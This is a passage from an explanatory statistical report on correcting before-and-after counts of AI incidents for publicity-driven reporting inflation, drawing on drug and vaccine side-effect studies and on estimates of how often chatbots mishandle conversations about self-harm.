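Comparison with the earlier year produced errors that varied widely between controls and mostly made the vaccine look harmful, while comparison within the same people was nearly unbiased. The results also show that an analyst who repeats a test every month and stops at the first significant result will get too many false alarms, even after calibration. Fixing the date of the analysis in advance is safer.

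In the wider evaluation by Schuemie and colleagues, a simpler version of the historical comparison, without any adjustment, predicted 3.4 cases of bruised toe in the four weeks after about 156,000 vaccinations. There were 14, so the vaccine appeared to make bruised toes 4.08 times as common (interval 2.30 to 6.62). The comparison within the same people gave a ratio of 1.07 (interval 0.59 to 1.81).

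Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, found the same problem when they used this kind of historical comparison for four types of vaccine in four US databases. Between 20% and 100% of the negative controls raised false alarms, depending on the vaccine, the database and the adjustments. Calibration reduced the rate to about 5%, but it also made the method miss more of the simulated effects.

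### What this means for a before-and-after comparison

An analyst who compares AI incidents before and after a failure is making a historical comparison. Comparing the same users during periods with and without exposure would be more reliable, but incident databases do not contain the records this requires.

The error rates from health records do not apply directly to AI incident databases. Schuemie and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to databases of voluntary reports. They also suspect that much of the error arose because the vaccinated people were more prone to illness than the people they were compared with. An analyst of AI incidents has no vaccinated group and compares two periods of the same database, but changes in recording practice can distort both kinds of comparison.

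The variation between controls is probably the more useful lesson. Large errors remained after adjusting for age and sex, which had seemed a sensible precaution, and Schuemie and colleagues say they would not have guessed this without the controls. An analyst of AI incidents who relies on a single control cannot detect variation between controls.

### How many controls an AI database can supply

Schuemie and colleagues typically use 50 to 100 controls, though some researchers use fewer. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* used 22, of which ten were falsely significant before calibration and none were afterwards.

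The controls in the H1N1 study were small, averaging 8.5 cases each after vaccination by the end of the season. An analyst of AI incidents could therefore use narrow categories if there were many of them. But 50 categories with eight entries each would require 400 entries in the earlier period alone, far more than the AI Incident Database's 148 for May to July 2026. The OECD monitor may have enough entries, but the analyst would still have to find 50 kinds of harm that the failure could not have affected.

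With only a few small controls, the estimate of the spread is nearly worthless. Four categories with the same growth in reporting would differ by chance as much as the invented ones about 20% of the time. The true spread could be anywhere from zero to 1.8, and at 1.8, sixfold differences in reporting growth would be common. By comparison, OHDSI's estimate of 0.28 in the sertraline study had a range of about 0.21 to 0.41.

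*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) reports more favourable results for small numbers of controls. In its simulations, an unmeasured factor distorted the results so that only 31% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect. Calibration with five controls that shared this factor raised the figure to 91%, even though the factor affected each outcome to a different degree. With five controls that did not share it, the figure rose only to 36%. Using 30 controls instead of five made little difference.

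The quality of the controls therefore matters more than their number, at least when each control is precise. Each simulated study had 50,000 participants, so chance had little influence on each control. A category with ten incidents is far less precise, and five such categories would not be enough to estimate the spread reliably. Besides negative controls, the procedure that Hwang and colleagues tested used simulated outcomes with known effects, and it usually performed worse without them.

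AI harm categories may not be independent of each other, since one busy submitter can increase the counts in several at once. Wang and colleagues found that the usual calibration method still worked reasonably well with correlated controls, but their simulation had 100 controls and 10,000 observations. Their improved method repeatedly analyzes random subsets of the data, which is impractical with a few dozen incidents.

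Schuemie and colleagues recommend removing each control in turn, calibrating it against the others and checking whether about 5% appear significant. With four controls, a single false positive would make the rate 25%, so the analyst can learn very little from this check.

An analyst with few controls can instead repeat the calculation for several assumed spreads. The second column of the table gives the range that would contain 95% of unequal-attention ratios.

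| Spread | Range of unequal-attention ratios | 95% interval for the corrected change | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1.04–3.65 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.82–1.22 | 1.01–3.76 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.68–1.48 | 0.93–4.08 | 0.039 |
| 0.3 | 0.56–1.80 | 0.82–4.60 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.38–2.66 | 0.61–6.23 | 0.132 |

At a spread of 0.2, the interval includes 1 even though the p-value is below 0.05, because the p-value comes from a one-sided test for an increase and the interval is two-sided.

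Schuemie and colleagues advise against choosing the spread by judgement because, in their experience, researchers severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves. Presenting the whole table avoids choosing one convenient value. In this example, the evidence for an increase is weak unless reporting grew at nearly the same rate across categories.

### Repeating the example with earlier incidents reported late

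The analyst can repeat the calculation using as the control earlier chatbot harms that were reported late. Suppose there were 8 such entries in the earlier period and 20 in the later one. The inflation factor is then 20 / 8 = 2.5, and the corrected change is 3.5 / 2.5 = 1.40.

The standard error is √(1/20 + 1/70 + 1/8 + 1/20) = 0.489, which gives a 95% interval of 0.54 to 3.65. More than half of the variance comes from the 8 early entries. With only one control of this kind, the analyst cannot estimate the spread among controls and add it to the variance.

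| Control | Growth in control entries | Corrected change | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated AI harms | 1.8 | 1.94 | 1.04–3.65 |
| Earlier incidents reported late | 2.5 | 1.40 | 0.54–3.65 |

The two estimates are consistent with each other. With counts this small, a difference at least as large as the one between 1.8 and 2.5 would arise by chance nearly half the time. But the estimates could lead to different main conclusions, since only the first interval excludes 1. An analyst who had named the late reports as the main control in advance would have to report 1.40 as the main result and say that the data do not establish an increase in harm.

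### How much unequal attention would remove the effect

Whichever control the analyst uses, the corrected change still contains the unequal-attention ratio. Rearranging the estimator gives

**true change in harm = corrected change ÷ unequal-attention ratio**

The analyst can try different values and see at which ones the increase disappears. The table shows this for the example with unrelated harms, using the interval without added spread.

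| Unequal-attention ratio | True change in harm | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 2.43 | 1.30–4.56 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.04–3.65 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.83–2.92 |
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.69–2.43 |
| 1.94 | 1.00 | 0.53–1.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.41–1.46 |

A ratio of 1.94 is enough to remove the effect. For instance, the reporting probability could have risen from 10% to 18% for the controls and from 10% to 35% for dangerous chatbot advice, with no change in harm. A much smaller ratio of 1.04, meaning that reporting of the target grew 4% more than reporting of the controls, would make the result statistically insignificant, because the lower end of the interval would fall from 1.04 to 1.

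For the late reports, a lower ratio of 1.40 would be enough, but the ratio itself is probably also closer to 1 because the old cases concern the same subject. The analyst should therefore judge each threshold against its own control.

Reporting probability cannot exceed 100%, which sometimes sets an upper limit on the unequal-attention ratio. If 40% of the target harms already reached the database before the failure, that probability could have grown at most 2.5-fold. With an inflation factor of 1.8, the ratio could then be at most 2.5 / 1.8 = 1.39, and harm must have risen by at least 40%, ignoring chance variation. This limit could be useful for conspicuous harms, such as deaths that lead to lawsuits, but it would probably be far too high to help with bad medical advice.

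Without such a limit, the analyst has to explain why the ratio should be below the threshold. Few medical researchers do this. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% of which gave reasons for assuming that the control and the variable of interest shared the same bias.

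## When the headlines favour one kind of harm

The correction is right only if publicity raises reporting of the target and the controls by the same factor. No one appears to have tested this on AI incidents, but several studies have followed reports of drug and vaccine side effects before and after news coverage. In some of these cases, the product did not change when the coverage began. If real harm stayed level, dividing the growth in one kind of report by the growth in another estimates the unequal-attention ratio.

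### Suicidal thoughts on the evening news

In 2017 the New Zealand government's pharmaceutical agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Two news outlets ran three articles about patients' complaints in February and April 2018. Between September and November, the country's most watched television news programme ran four items on the subject. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted how many reports about the drug the national monitoring centre received each month.

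The television items mentioned suicidal thoughts. For comparison, the researchers picked three symptoms that the items had not mentioned and that people had reported about as often before the coverage.

| Reports per month | Before any coverage | During television coverage | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All reports about the drug | 6.00 | 79.25 | 13-fold |
| Suicidal thoughts (named on air) | 0.40 | 24.00 | 60-fold |
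| Dizziness | 0.20 | 7.00 | 35-fold |
| Drug withdrawal syndrome | 0.40 | 4.25 | 11-fold |
| Irritability | 0.20 | 4.75 | 24-fold |
| The three unnamed symptoms together | 0.80 | 16.00 | 20-fold |

If an analyst had used the three unnamed symptoms as controls, the inflation factor would have been 20, and extra reporting alone would have raised reports of suicidal thoughts from 0.40 to 8 a month. The centre received 24, which is 60 times the earlier rate, so the other 16 would have looked like real harm. But the patients had changed tablets the year before, and nothing about the tablets is known to have changed in September 2018. If the true frequency of suicidal thoughts did not change either, those 16 were also due to extra reporting, and the unequal-attention ratio was 60 / 20 = 3.

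The figure of 3 is very uncertain because the early counts are tiny. The averages of 0.40 and 0.80 a month represent two and four reports over five months. One more early report of suicidal thoughts would have lowered the ratio to 2. Even if publicity had affected all four symptoms equally, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in five.

Using all side effects other than suicidal thoughts as the control gives a steadier estimate, because the early figure is based on 33 mentions instead of four. Mentions of these side effects rose 32-fold, from 6.60 to 211.75 a month. With this control, the ratio is 1.9, and 11 of the 24 monthly reports would look like real harm. The ratio is probably slightly too small, because the control includes a few other symptoms that the television items named, such as "brain zaps".

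Being named on air may not be the only reason suicidal thoughts rose most. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* antidepressants, a study of children and adolescents, notes that people may report highly noticeable events such as suicidality more readily than less noticeable ones. Here the most alarming symptom was also the one in the headlines, so we cannot separate the two influences in these data. AI incidents pose the same problem, because journalists tend to put the most serious harm in the headline.

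Some of the additional suicidal thoughts may also have been real. MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023), in *Health Scares*, define a nocebo effect as harm caused by negative expectations rather than by any physical effect of the thing people fear. The 2020 study explains the New Zealand reports mainly in this way, with worried patients watching themselves more closely and blaming the tablets for what they noticed. If the broadcasts made some patients feel worse, true harm rose and the unequal-attention ratio was lower than the calculation suggests. Publicity can create real AI harms too, for instance when news about an app that makes fake nude images brings it new users.

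The increase ended quickly. The centre received 24 reports in total in August and from January to March, the months on either side of the television coverage. That is six a month, the same as the average before any coverage. Patients were presumably still taking the same tablets, so a lasting fault in the drug is unlikely to explain the increase. An analyst of AI incidents who began the later period a few months after the headlines could miss such a burst entirely.

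People also listed more side effects per report, about 1.2 before the coverage and 3.0 during it, so the number of side effects grew 34-fold while the number of reports grew 13-fold. Something similar could happen in an AI incident database that lets editors attach several harm labels to one incident, since articles written during a scandal may mention more kinds of harm. Counting each incident once, under its main harm, prevents extra labels from inflating the counts.

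### Three broadcasts about one drug

Unequal attention can also change during a single scare. In 2008 New Zealand television reported complaints about a new formulation of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone taken as a tablet. Faasse, Gamble and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared the month before each of three television stories with the month after.

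After the first story, the median number of reports rose from 0 to 13.5 a day, and reports of the symptoms named on television rose especially sharply. After the second, the median rose from 6 to 18.5 a day, but only symptoms named on television were reported significantly more often. After the third, it rose from 12 to 15.5 a day, an increase that could be due to chance, and only one of the two symptoms named in that story was reported significantly more often.

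The second result is the clearest sign of unequal attention, although reports of unnamed symptoms may have risen by too little to reach statistical significance. The third result is just as instructive for an analyst. The first two stories had already raised reporting far above normal, so someone who compared reports from before and after the third story would find an increase of about 30% and wrongly conclude that publicity had little effect.

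An AI scandal often draws attention in waves, such as after the first news story, then a lawsuit, then a parliamentary hearing. The first wave may raise reporting of many kinds of harm, while later waves may raise it only for the kinds in the headlines. An inflation factor estimated from the first wave is therefore a poor guide to later ones.

### Controls from another product

The unnamed symptoms in New Zealand at least involved the same drug as the headlines. Harms from unrelated AI systems are more like reports about a different product, and counting them can fail to reveal the inflation at all.

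In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper, later retracted, that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, Motta and Stecula (2021) examined 74,850 VAERS reports about the vaccine. They fitted trend lines to the monthly counts before and after publication and measured the jump between them. The jump averaged about 70 reports a month across six versions of the analysis, with an interval of 52 to 89. In one sentence they describe this as a weekly increase, but the six tests used monthly counts.

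They then repeated the analysis for the Hib vaccine, which protects children against a bacterial infection and which Wakefield's paper did not mention, and found no significant jump. This supported their argument, because a change in the reporting system or a general loss of trust in vaccines should have raised reports about Hib too.

The same result would mislead an analyst who wanted to correct the MMR count. Before 1998, VAERS usually received fewer than 2,000 MMR reports a year, or at most about 167 a month, so 70 more in a month is an increase by a factor of at least 1.4. With Hib as the control, the inflation factor would be about 1. The correction would therefore remove none of the increase, and the analyst would attribute it all to harm, although the vaccine was no more dangerous in March 1998 than in January.

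The Hib result is less solid than the MMR result. Reports about Hib rose slightly after publication, and the jump disappears only if the analysis allows for a curved trend in the earlier years. Motta and Stecula also counted all MMR reports together, so their study can't show whether Wakefield's paper also made parents report more fevers and rashes after MMR. If it had that effect, a harmless complaint about the same vaccine would have been a much better control than Hib.

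Vaccines for the same age group can also receive very different amounts of attention. *The role of media and the Internet on vaccine adverse event reporting* (2014) compared Gardasil, which protects against human papillomavirus (HPV), with the meningitis vaccine Menactra during their first two and a half years on the US market. Gardasil received more newspaper coverage and more internet searches, and VAERS reports followed the same pattern. Newspaper coverage of Gardasil peaked in February 2007 and then declined, but searches held steady and predicted the later rise in reports.

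Searches and reports would both increase as more people received the vaccine, so this association does not prove that searching led people to file reports. It still suggests that counting newspaper articles is not enough to judge whether a target and a control received equal attention. An analyst of AI incidents could also compare how often people searched for each subject.

A Dutch case lets us directly compare controls from the same drug with controls from other drugs. In March 2007, about two million people watched a television programme that raised doubts about statins, which lower cholesterol. Three weeks later, a second broadcast told viewers they could report side effects to the national monitoring centre. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2010) found that patients' reports about statins rose from 30 in the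 four months before March to 251 in the four months starting in March. Reports about all other drugs rose from 303 to 353.

Statin reports therefore grew 8.4-fold, while reports on other drugs grew 1.2-fold. Using the other drugs as a control would correct for almost none of the increase in statin reports, and the unequal-attention ratio would be 7.2.

Within the statin reports, the mix of complaints changed much less. Of eight complaints the programme had mentioned, only muscle pain and joint pain made up a significantly larger share of reports afterwards. Van Hunsel and colleagues conclude that media attention does not necessarily distort the reporting odds ratio. They also found a correlation of 0.83 between the ratios before and after the broadcast, but this is weaker support than it appears, because the correlation would be high even if every ratio had doubled. Some complaints were also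 too rare to judge. The share of reports that mentioned memory problems more than doubled, but only from 4 of 154 reports to 16 of 251.

The programme had not mentioned stomach and bowel complaints, so they can serve as a control within the statin reports. The table compares the cases, with ratios calculated from the published counts on the assumption that true harm did not change.

| Publicity | Target | Control | Unequal-attention ratio |
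|---|---|---|---:|
| Statins on Dutch television | Muscle pain | Stomach and bowel complaints, same drugs | 1.4 |
| Statins on Dutch television | Joint pain | Stomach and bowel complaints, same drugs | 2.0 |
| Statins on Dutch television | All statin reports | Reports about other drugs | 7.2 |
| Venlafaxine on New Zealand television | Suicidal thoughts | All other side effects, same drug | 1.9 |
| Venlafaxine on New Zealand television | Suicidal thoughts | Three unnamed symptoms, same drug | 3.0 |
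| Wakefield's paper | All MMR reports | Reports about the Hib vaccine | At least 1.4 |

None of the ratios is below 1, so in every case the correction would have left some reporting inflation in the result. In the invented chatbot example, a ratio of 1.94 was enough to remove the whole increase in harm, and several of these ratios are about that large or larger. They don't transfer directly to AI incidents, but they make a ratio of 2 or 3 plausible.

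Who files the reports also matters. Doctors and pharmacists in the Netherlands can report side effects too, but their reports did not show the same peak after the broadcast. If a scandal mainly prompts the public to file reports, a control category that depends on experts, such as security flaws that researchers disclose, may hardly increase.

### Safety alerts that prompted few extra reports

News coverage does not always increase reporting, and a large study of official warnings found little effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared reports to the US Food and Drug Administration before and after the agency issued alerts about 100 drugs. For 43 of these drugs, they had enough earlier data to add a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. If alerts stimulate reporting, reports should grow more after the real date than after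 the sham date.

From the two quarters before each date to the two quarters after it, reports rose by at least 1% for 21 drugs with the real alert and for 25 with the sham alert. Among 61 pairs of a drug and a side effect named in its alert, reports rose for 26 pairs after the real alert and for 25 after the sham one. The next table counts only increases of at least 50%.

| Increase of at least 50% | After real alert | After sham alert |
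|---|---:|---:|
| All reports about the drug, two quarters (43 drugs) | 7 | 7 |
| All reports about the drug, four quarters (43 drugs) | 12 | 12 |
| Side effect named in the alert, two quarters (61 pairs) | 10 | 14 |
| Side effect named in the alert, four quarters (61 pairs) | 17 | 33 |

The last row probably does not mean that alerts discourage reporting. The four quarters after a sham alert were also the "before" period for the real one. If a growing number of reports led the FDA to issue the alert, that growth would appear as an increase after the sham alert and make any further increase after the real one look small. This affects the two-quarter comparison less.

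Hoffman and colleagues had no figures on how many people took each drug. Doctors may prescribe a drug less after a warning. Fewer people would then have side effects to report, which could hide a greater readiness to report them. AdverseEvents, Inc., a private company that employed four of the five researchers, paid for the study.

A smaller study of 31 drugs, *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database*, found a similar pattern. After an FDA alert or a label change, reports rose for 11 drugs and fell or stayed the same for 20. The study concludes that publicity does not cause over-reporting in this database. That conclusion is too strong because an average near zero can hide a few large increases, and Hoffman and colleagues did find clear increases for some drugs.

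These results can be reconciled with the television studies. Hoffman and colleagues point out that most earlier research examined a single drug or group of drugs, and researchers are more likely to study a scare that visibly increased reports. The FDA alerts were a broader sample, and many may have received little press, though Hoffman and colleagues had no data on media coverage. The form of the publicity also seems to matter. In New Zealand, reports about venlafaxine averaged 25.5 a month around the three newspaper articles and 79 a month around the four television items.

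A widely covered AI failure probably affects reporting more like a television scare than like a letter to doctors. But news coverage does not necessarily increase reporting. An estimated inflation factor close to 1 may be correct, but it is hard to distinguish from an estimate that is too low because the publicity increased reports of the publicised harm and not of the control.

### How coverage of AI harms shifts

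Attention to AI harms also appears to be uneven. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries in its monitor into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes make up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others a share that rises and falls.

A theme's share of incidents can shrink without its entries falling if the total is growing. OECD researchers told the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in January 2026 that reported incidents were rising in number but remained a stable proportion of all AI news events (OECD, 2026). If incidents as a whole keep pace with AI news, a theme with a shrinking share of incidents must be falling behind that news. An analyst who used such a theme as a control would underestimate the growth in reporting elsewhere.

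The AI Incident Database has changed in a similar way. According to the TIME article on its figures, reports of people using AI for scams, disinformation and other malicious purposes have grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other category. Because reports of discrimination fell in 2025, using them as the control for a chatbot scandal that year could have produced an inflation factor below 1.

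An analysis on the AI Incident Database website found that robots and self-driving cars were both prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then kept growing, while coverage of robots declined sharply. The analysis gives a change in journalists' focus as a possible explanation.

None of these figures separates attention from harm. They also cover years, while the correction depends on what happens in the 90 days after a failure.

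### When controls lose their place in the news

VAERS can accept any number of reports, so a wave of complaints about one vaccine does not prevent anyone from reporting another. After the Dutch programme on statins, reports about other drugs even rose slightly. But newspapers have limited space and staff, and the editors of the AI Incident Database have limited time, so a story about the headline topic may replace a story about something else.

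In this invented example, 20 target incidents and 40 control incidents enter a database in the 90 days before a scandal. Afterwards, real harm stays the same, but journalists want more stories about the target and write 35. The number of control stories depends on how much space newspapers give to AI harms in total.

| Total room afterwards | Target entries | Control entries | Growth in target | Inflation factor | Corrected change |
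|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 (unchanged) | 35 | 25 | 1.75 | 0.63 | 2.80 |
| 75 | 35 | 40 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 90 | 35 | 55 | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.27 |
| 105 | 35 | 70 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The right answer is 1 in every row, because harm did not change. If the newspapers don't publish more stories in total, the 15 additional target stories replace 15 control stories and the inflation factor falls below 1. Dividing by that factor raises the apparent increase from 75% to 180%, so the uncorrected figure is closer to the truth.

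Crowding out matters less when the target is a small part of the database. Dangerous chatbot cases, for example, made up 11 of the AI Incident Database's 148 incidents for May to July 2026. If the editors could process only 148 incidents and chatbot cases doubled to 22, the other incidents would fall from 137 to 126, or by 8%. The corrected change would be a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.0. The error becomes serious when one scandal takes up a large part of the coverage, or when the analyst uses a few small controls that compete directly with the target, such as other stories on the technology pages.

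Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in an AI incident database, but an analyst can look for signs of it. If editors were too busy to add the missing control incidents, those incidents should appear once the editors catch up. The analyst can count the same 90 days again six months later and see whether the control categories have gained more late entries than the target category. If journalists never wrote the stories, the incidents will probably stay missing, so a second count will not help.

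Control counts can also fall because a database collects fewer articles of every kind for a few months. In that case, an inflation factor below 1 is correct and the target count does need to be raised. The total number of AI news events in the OECD monitor can help show whether this happened. If that total fell along with the control counts, reporting probably fell for all kinds of harm. If it held steady or grew while the control counts fell, coverage of the headline topic may have displaced coverage of the control harms, and the analyst should not divide by the factor.

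### Controls closer to the headline

One remedy is to choose controls that are more like the target. The Dutch data support this, since the unequal-attention ratio was 7.2 with other drugs as the control but only 1.4 to 2.0 with other complaints about statins. Extra attention can also spread to similar products, as it did after the withdrawal of cerivastatin. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* calls this a "spillover effect". After a scandal about a chatbot's medical advice, stories about the same chatbot's bad legal or financial advice would probably get more of the extra attention than stories about facial recognition.

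The drawback is that a failure is also more likely to change these harms. Patients whose dose of venlafaxine suddenly drops can become dizzy and irritable, and can develop withdrawal syndrome. If the new tablets in New Zealand had delivered too little of the drug, all three of these unnamed symptoms would have become more common. An analyst who used them as controls would have treated this real harm as reporting inflation and subtracted it.

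A faulty update may likewise make a chatbot worse at legal and medical questions alike, or tighter safeguards after the scandal may reduce the control harm. The estimator then contains two errors:

**corrected change = true change in target harm × unequal-attention ratio ÷ growth in control harm**

Suppose a failure has doubled the target harm, so the right answer is 2. All the numbers in the table are invented.

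| Control | Unequal-attention ratio | Growth in control harm | Corrected change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facial recognition errors | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Legal advice, which the same fault made worse | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Legal advice, after the company tightened its safeguards | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

In the first two rows, one estimate is too high and the other too low, so the true value lies between them. This is the best reason to use both kinds of control. But if the company tightened its safeguards, both estimates are too high, and a range of 3.4 to 4.0 would not include the true value.

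Chatbot harms that happened earlier but were reported late avoid much of this trade-off. For any other control close to the headline harm, the analyst has to find out what the company changed, when, and which kinds of advice the change affected.

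## Checking whether harm or use really changed

Suppose an analyst finds a perfect control, so that publicity raised its reporting probability exactly as much as that of the target harm. The corrected change is then right, but it still combines two things:

**corrected change = growth in exposure × growth in harm per unit of exposure**

In the invented chatbot example, the corrected change was 1.94. To find out whether the chatbot became more dangerous to use, the analyst has to divide this by the growth in use, which no incident database records.

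| Change in use | Growth in use | Growth in harm per use |
|---|---:|---:|
| A quarter of the use disappears | 0.75 | 2.59 |
| No change | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Use grows by half | 1.50 | 1.29 |
| Use more than doubles | 2.20 | 0.88 |

Use can change considerably within 90 days. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. At a steady pace, that is about 41% every three months, although spending also depends on prices.

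The control products need the same check. Mengesha and colleagues cite a report that police searches with one commercial facial-recognition system doubled in about a year. If wrongful arrests grew at the same rate, entries about them would rise by about 19% in three months even if reporting did not change.

### How a failure changes the harm itself

When journalists explain how someone misused a chatbot, other people may try the same thing. The resulting harm is real and belongs in the corrected change, but it does not mean the chatbot has become worse.

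Blocking a product can reduce total harm by reducing use, even if each use stays as dangerous as before. Use of Grok presumably fell in Malaysia and Indonesia when they blocked it, but some users may have moved to other image generators and caused the same harm with those. An analyst should therefore count harm across all similar products.

Companies may also fix a product while the analyst is still counting incidents. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently, and that it planned further changes over the next 120 days (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its models then gave about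 65% fewer undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

Suppose a scandal had broken on 2 September and the whole improvement had come on 3 October. A 90-day count starting on the day of the scandal would include 31 days at the old level of harm and 59 days at 35% of it. With constant use, average harm would be 57% of its earlier level, which is too low for the first 31 days and too high for the rest. If there are enough entries, the analyst should count those from before and after the repair separately.

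### Estimating harm without counting news stories

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate harm and use separately. The analyst begins with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, preferably from direct measurements. If none exist, the analyst combines indirect figures or asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

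The method then compares the two growth rates. If use grows and harm per use falls, the trend is "mitigating", even if total harm is rising. If both grow, it is "escalating". If use falls and harm per use rises, it is "concentrating", and if both fall, it is "receding".

Their main example concerns people in the United States who turn to chatbots for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No one publishes this number, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it for 2024 and 2025 as follows:

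1. They estimated weekly US users of all chatbots from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, the share of its users in the United States and its share of chatbot web traffic. The result rises from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.
3. They multiplied the relevant conversations by the share of undesired responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October.

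| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

By this estimate, harmful conversations increased by about two thirds, but only because relevant conversations tripled. The average conversation became safer, so Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating.

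### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

The number of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the undesired share, so dividing it by the number of relevant conversations gives the undesired share again. The user numbers and the 0.15% cancel out, so the finding that each conversation became safer comes entirely from OpenAI's test scores.

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and users in 2024 may have behaved differently. If only 0.075% of users had relevant conversations in 2024, the number of these conversations would have grown sixfold and the number of harmful ones 3.3-fold. The share of these conversations that were harmful would still have fallen from 60% to 33%.

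The test scores are a weak basis for estimating how many conversations were harmful. OpenAI chose difficult cases and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably much too high. The growth between them could still be about right if errors fell in the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in the tests.

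OpenAI published several measures of how much the October 2025 model improved on earlier ones. The two standard safety tests in the table come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), with the reductions calculated from the scores.

| Measure for self-harm conversations | Earlier model | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---:|
| Estimate from live conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 65% |
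| Automated test with difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | 61% |
| Standard test, self-harm intent | GPT-5, August 2025 | 47% |
| Standard test, self-harm instructions | GPT-5, August 2025 | 44% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% |

All five point to an improvement, but its size varies among them. Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that undesired responses fell by 87%, from 60% to 8% of responses, between GPT-4o and the October model, whereas the clinicians found a fall of 52%. If the clinicians' figure is right and the number of users grew steadily during 2025, harm per conversation would have fallen by 19% to 29% instead of 44%, depending on how good the August model already was. The number of harmful conversations would have grown by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4.

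The assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT matters more as ChatGPT's share of use shrinks. Mengesha and colleagues put its share at about 80% at the start of 2024 and 60% at the end of 2025. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Companion chatbots, which play a character and tend to agree with the user, are popular with teenagers, and most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers.

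If the other chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and had not improved, the harmful share that year would have been 42%. That is still lower than 60%, so the direction of the result would not change. The same may not be true for teenagers alone.

OpenAI also has an obvious interest in these numbers. It defines what a desired response is, decides when to publish, and stands to gain with customers and in court if its product appears to be improving. It does warn that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly alter the results, and that later figures may not be comparable. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

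OpenAI also has limited capacity to check conversations by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

Outside tests provide some check on the company's account. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas. That same month, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered that report along with findings that alerts meant for parents had not worked.

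Such tests can prove that a safeguard fails. But a group that campaigns for child safety has reason to look for the worst failures, and its tests do not measure how often ordinary users encounter those failures.

### What the weight of 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, but their assumptions imply a higher probability that harm per conversation fell.

The method assigns each estimate an uncertainty factor. The chosen factor for harm is 2, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The chosen factor for exposure is 1.5. A computer draws many random sets of values from these ranges and classifies each set, treating changes smaller than about 5% as no change.

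The weights can be approximated without random draws:

1. Use grows and harm per conversation falls in about 82.3% of cases.
2. Both grow in about 13.5%, and the remaining cases show no clear change.
3. The difference between 82.3% and 13.5% is 68.8%. The method treats this as the part of the evidence that it can classify and labels the other 31.2% "unclassifiable".
4. It divides the 68.8% in the proportion 82.3 to 13.5, which gives 59.1% for "mitigating" and 9.7% for "escalating".

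The published weights are nearly the same, at 58.6%, 9.8% and 31.6%. The subtraction in the third step makes the method more cautious when the evidence conflicts. Without the subtraction, the probability of a clear fall in harm per conversation is about 82%.

Both numbers depend on the uncertainty factors, which Mengesha and colleagues call rough estimates.

| Uncertainty factor for harm | Approximate weight on "mitigating" |
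|---:|---:|
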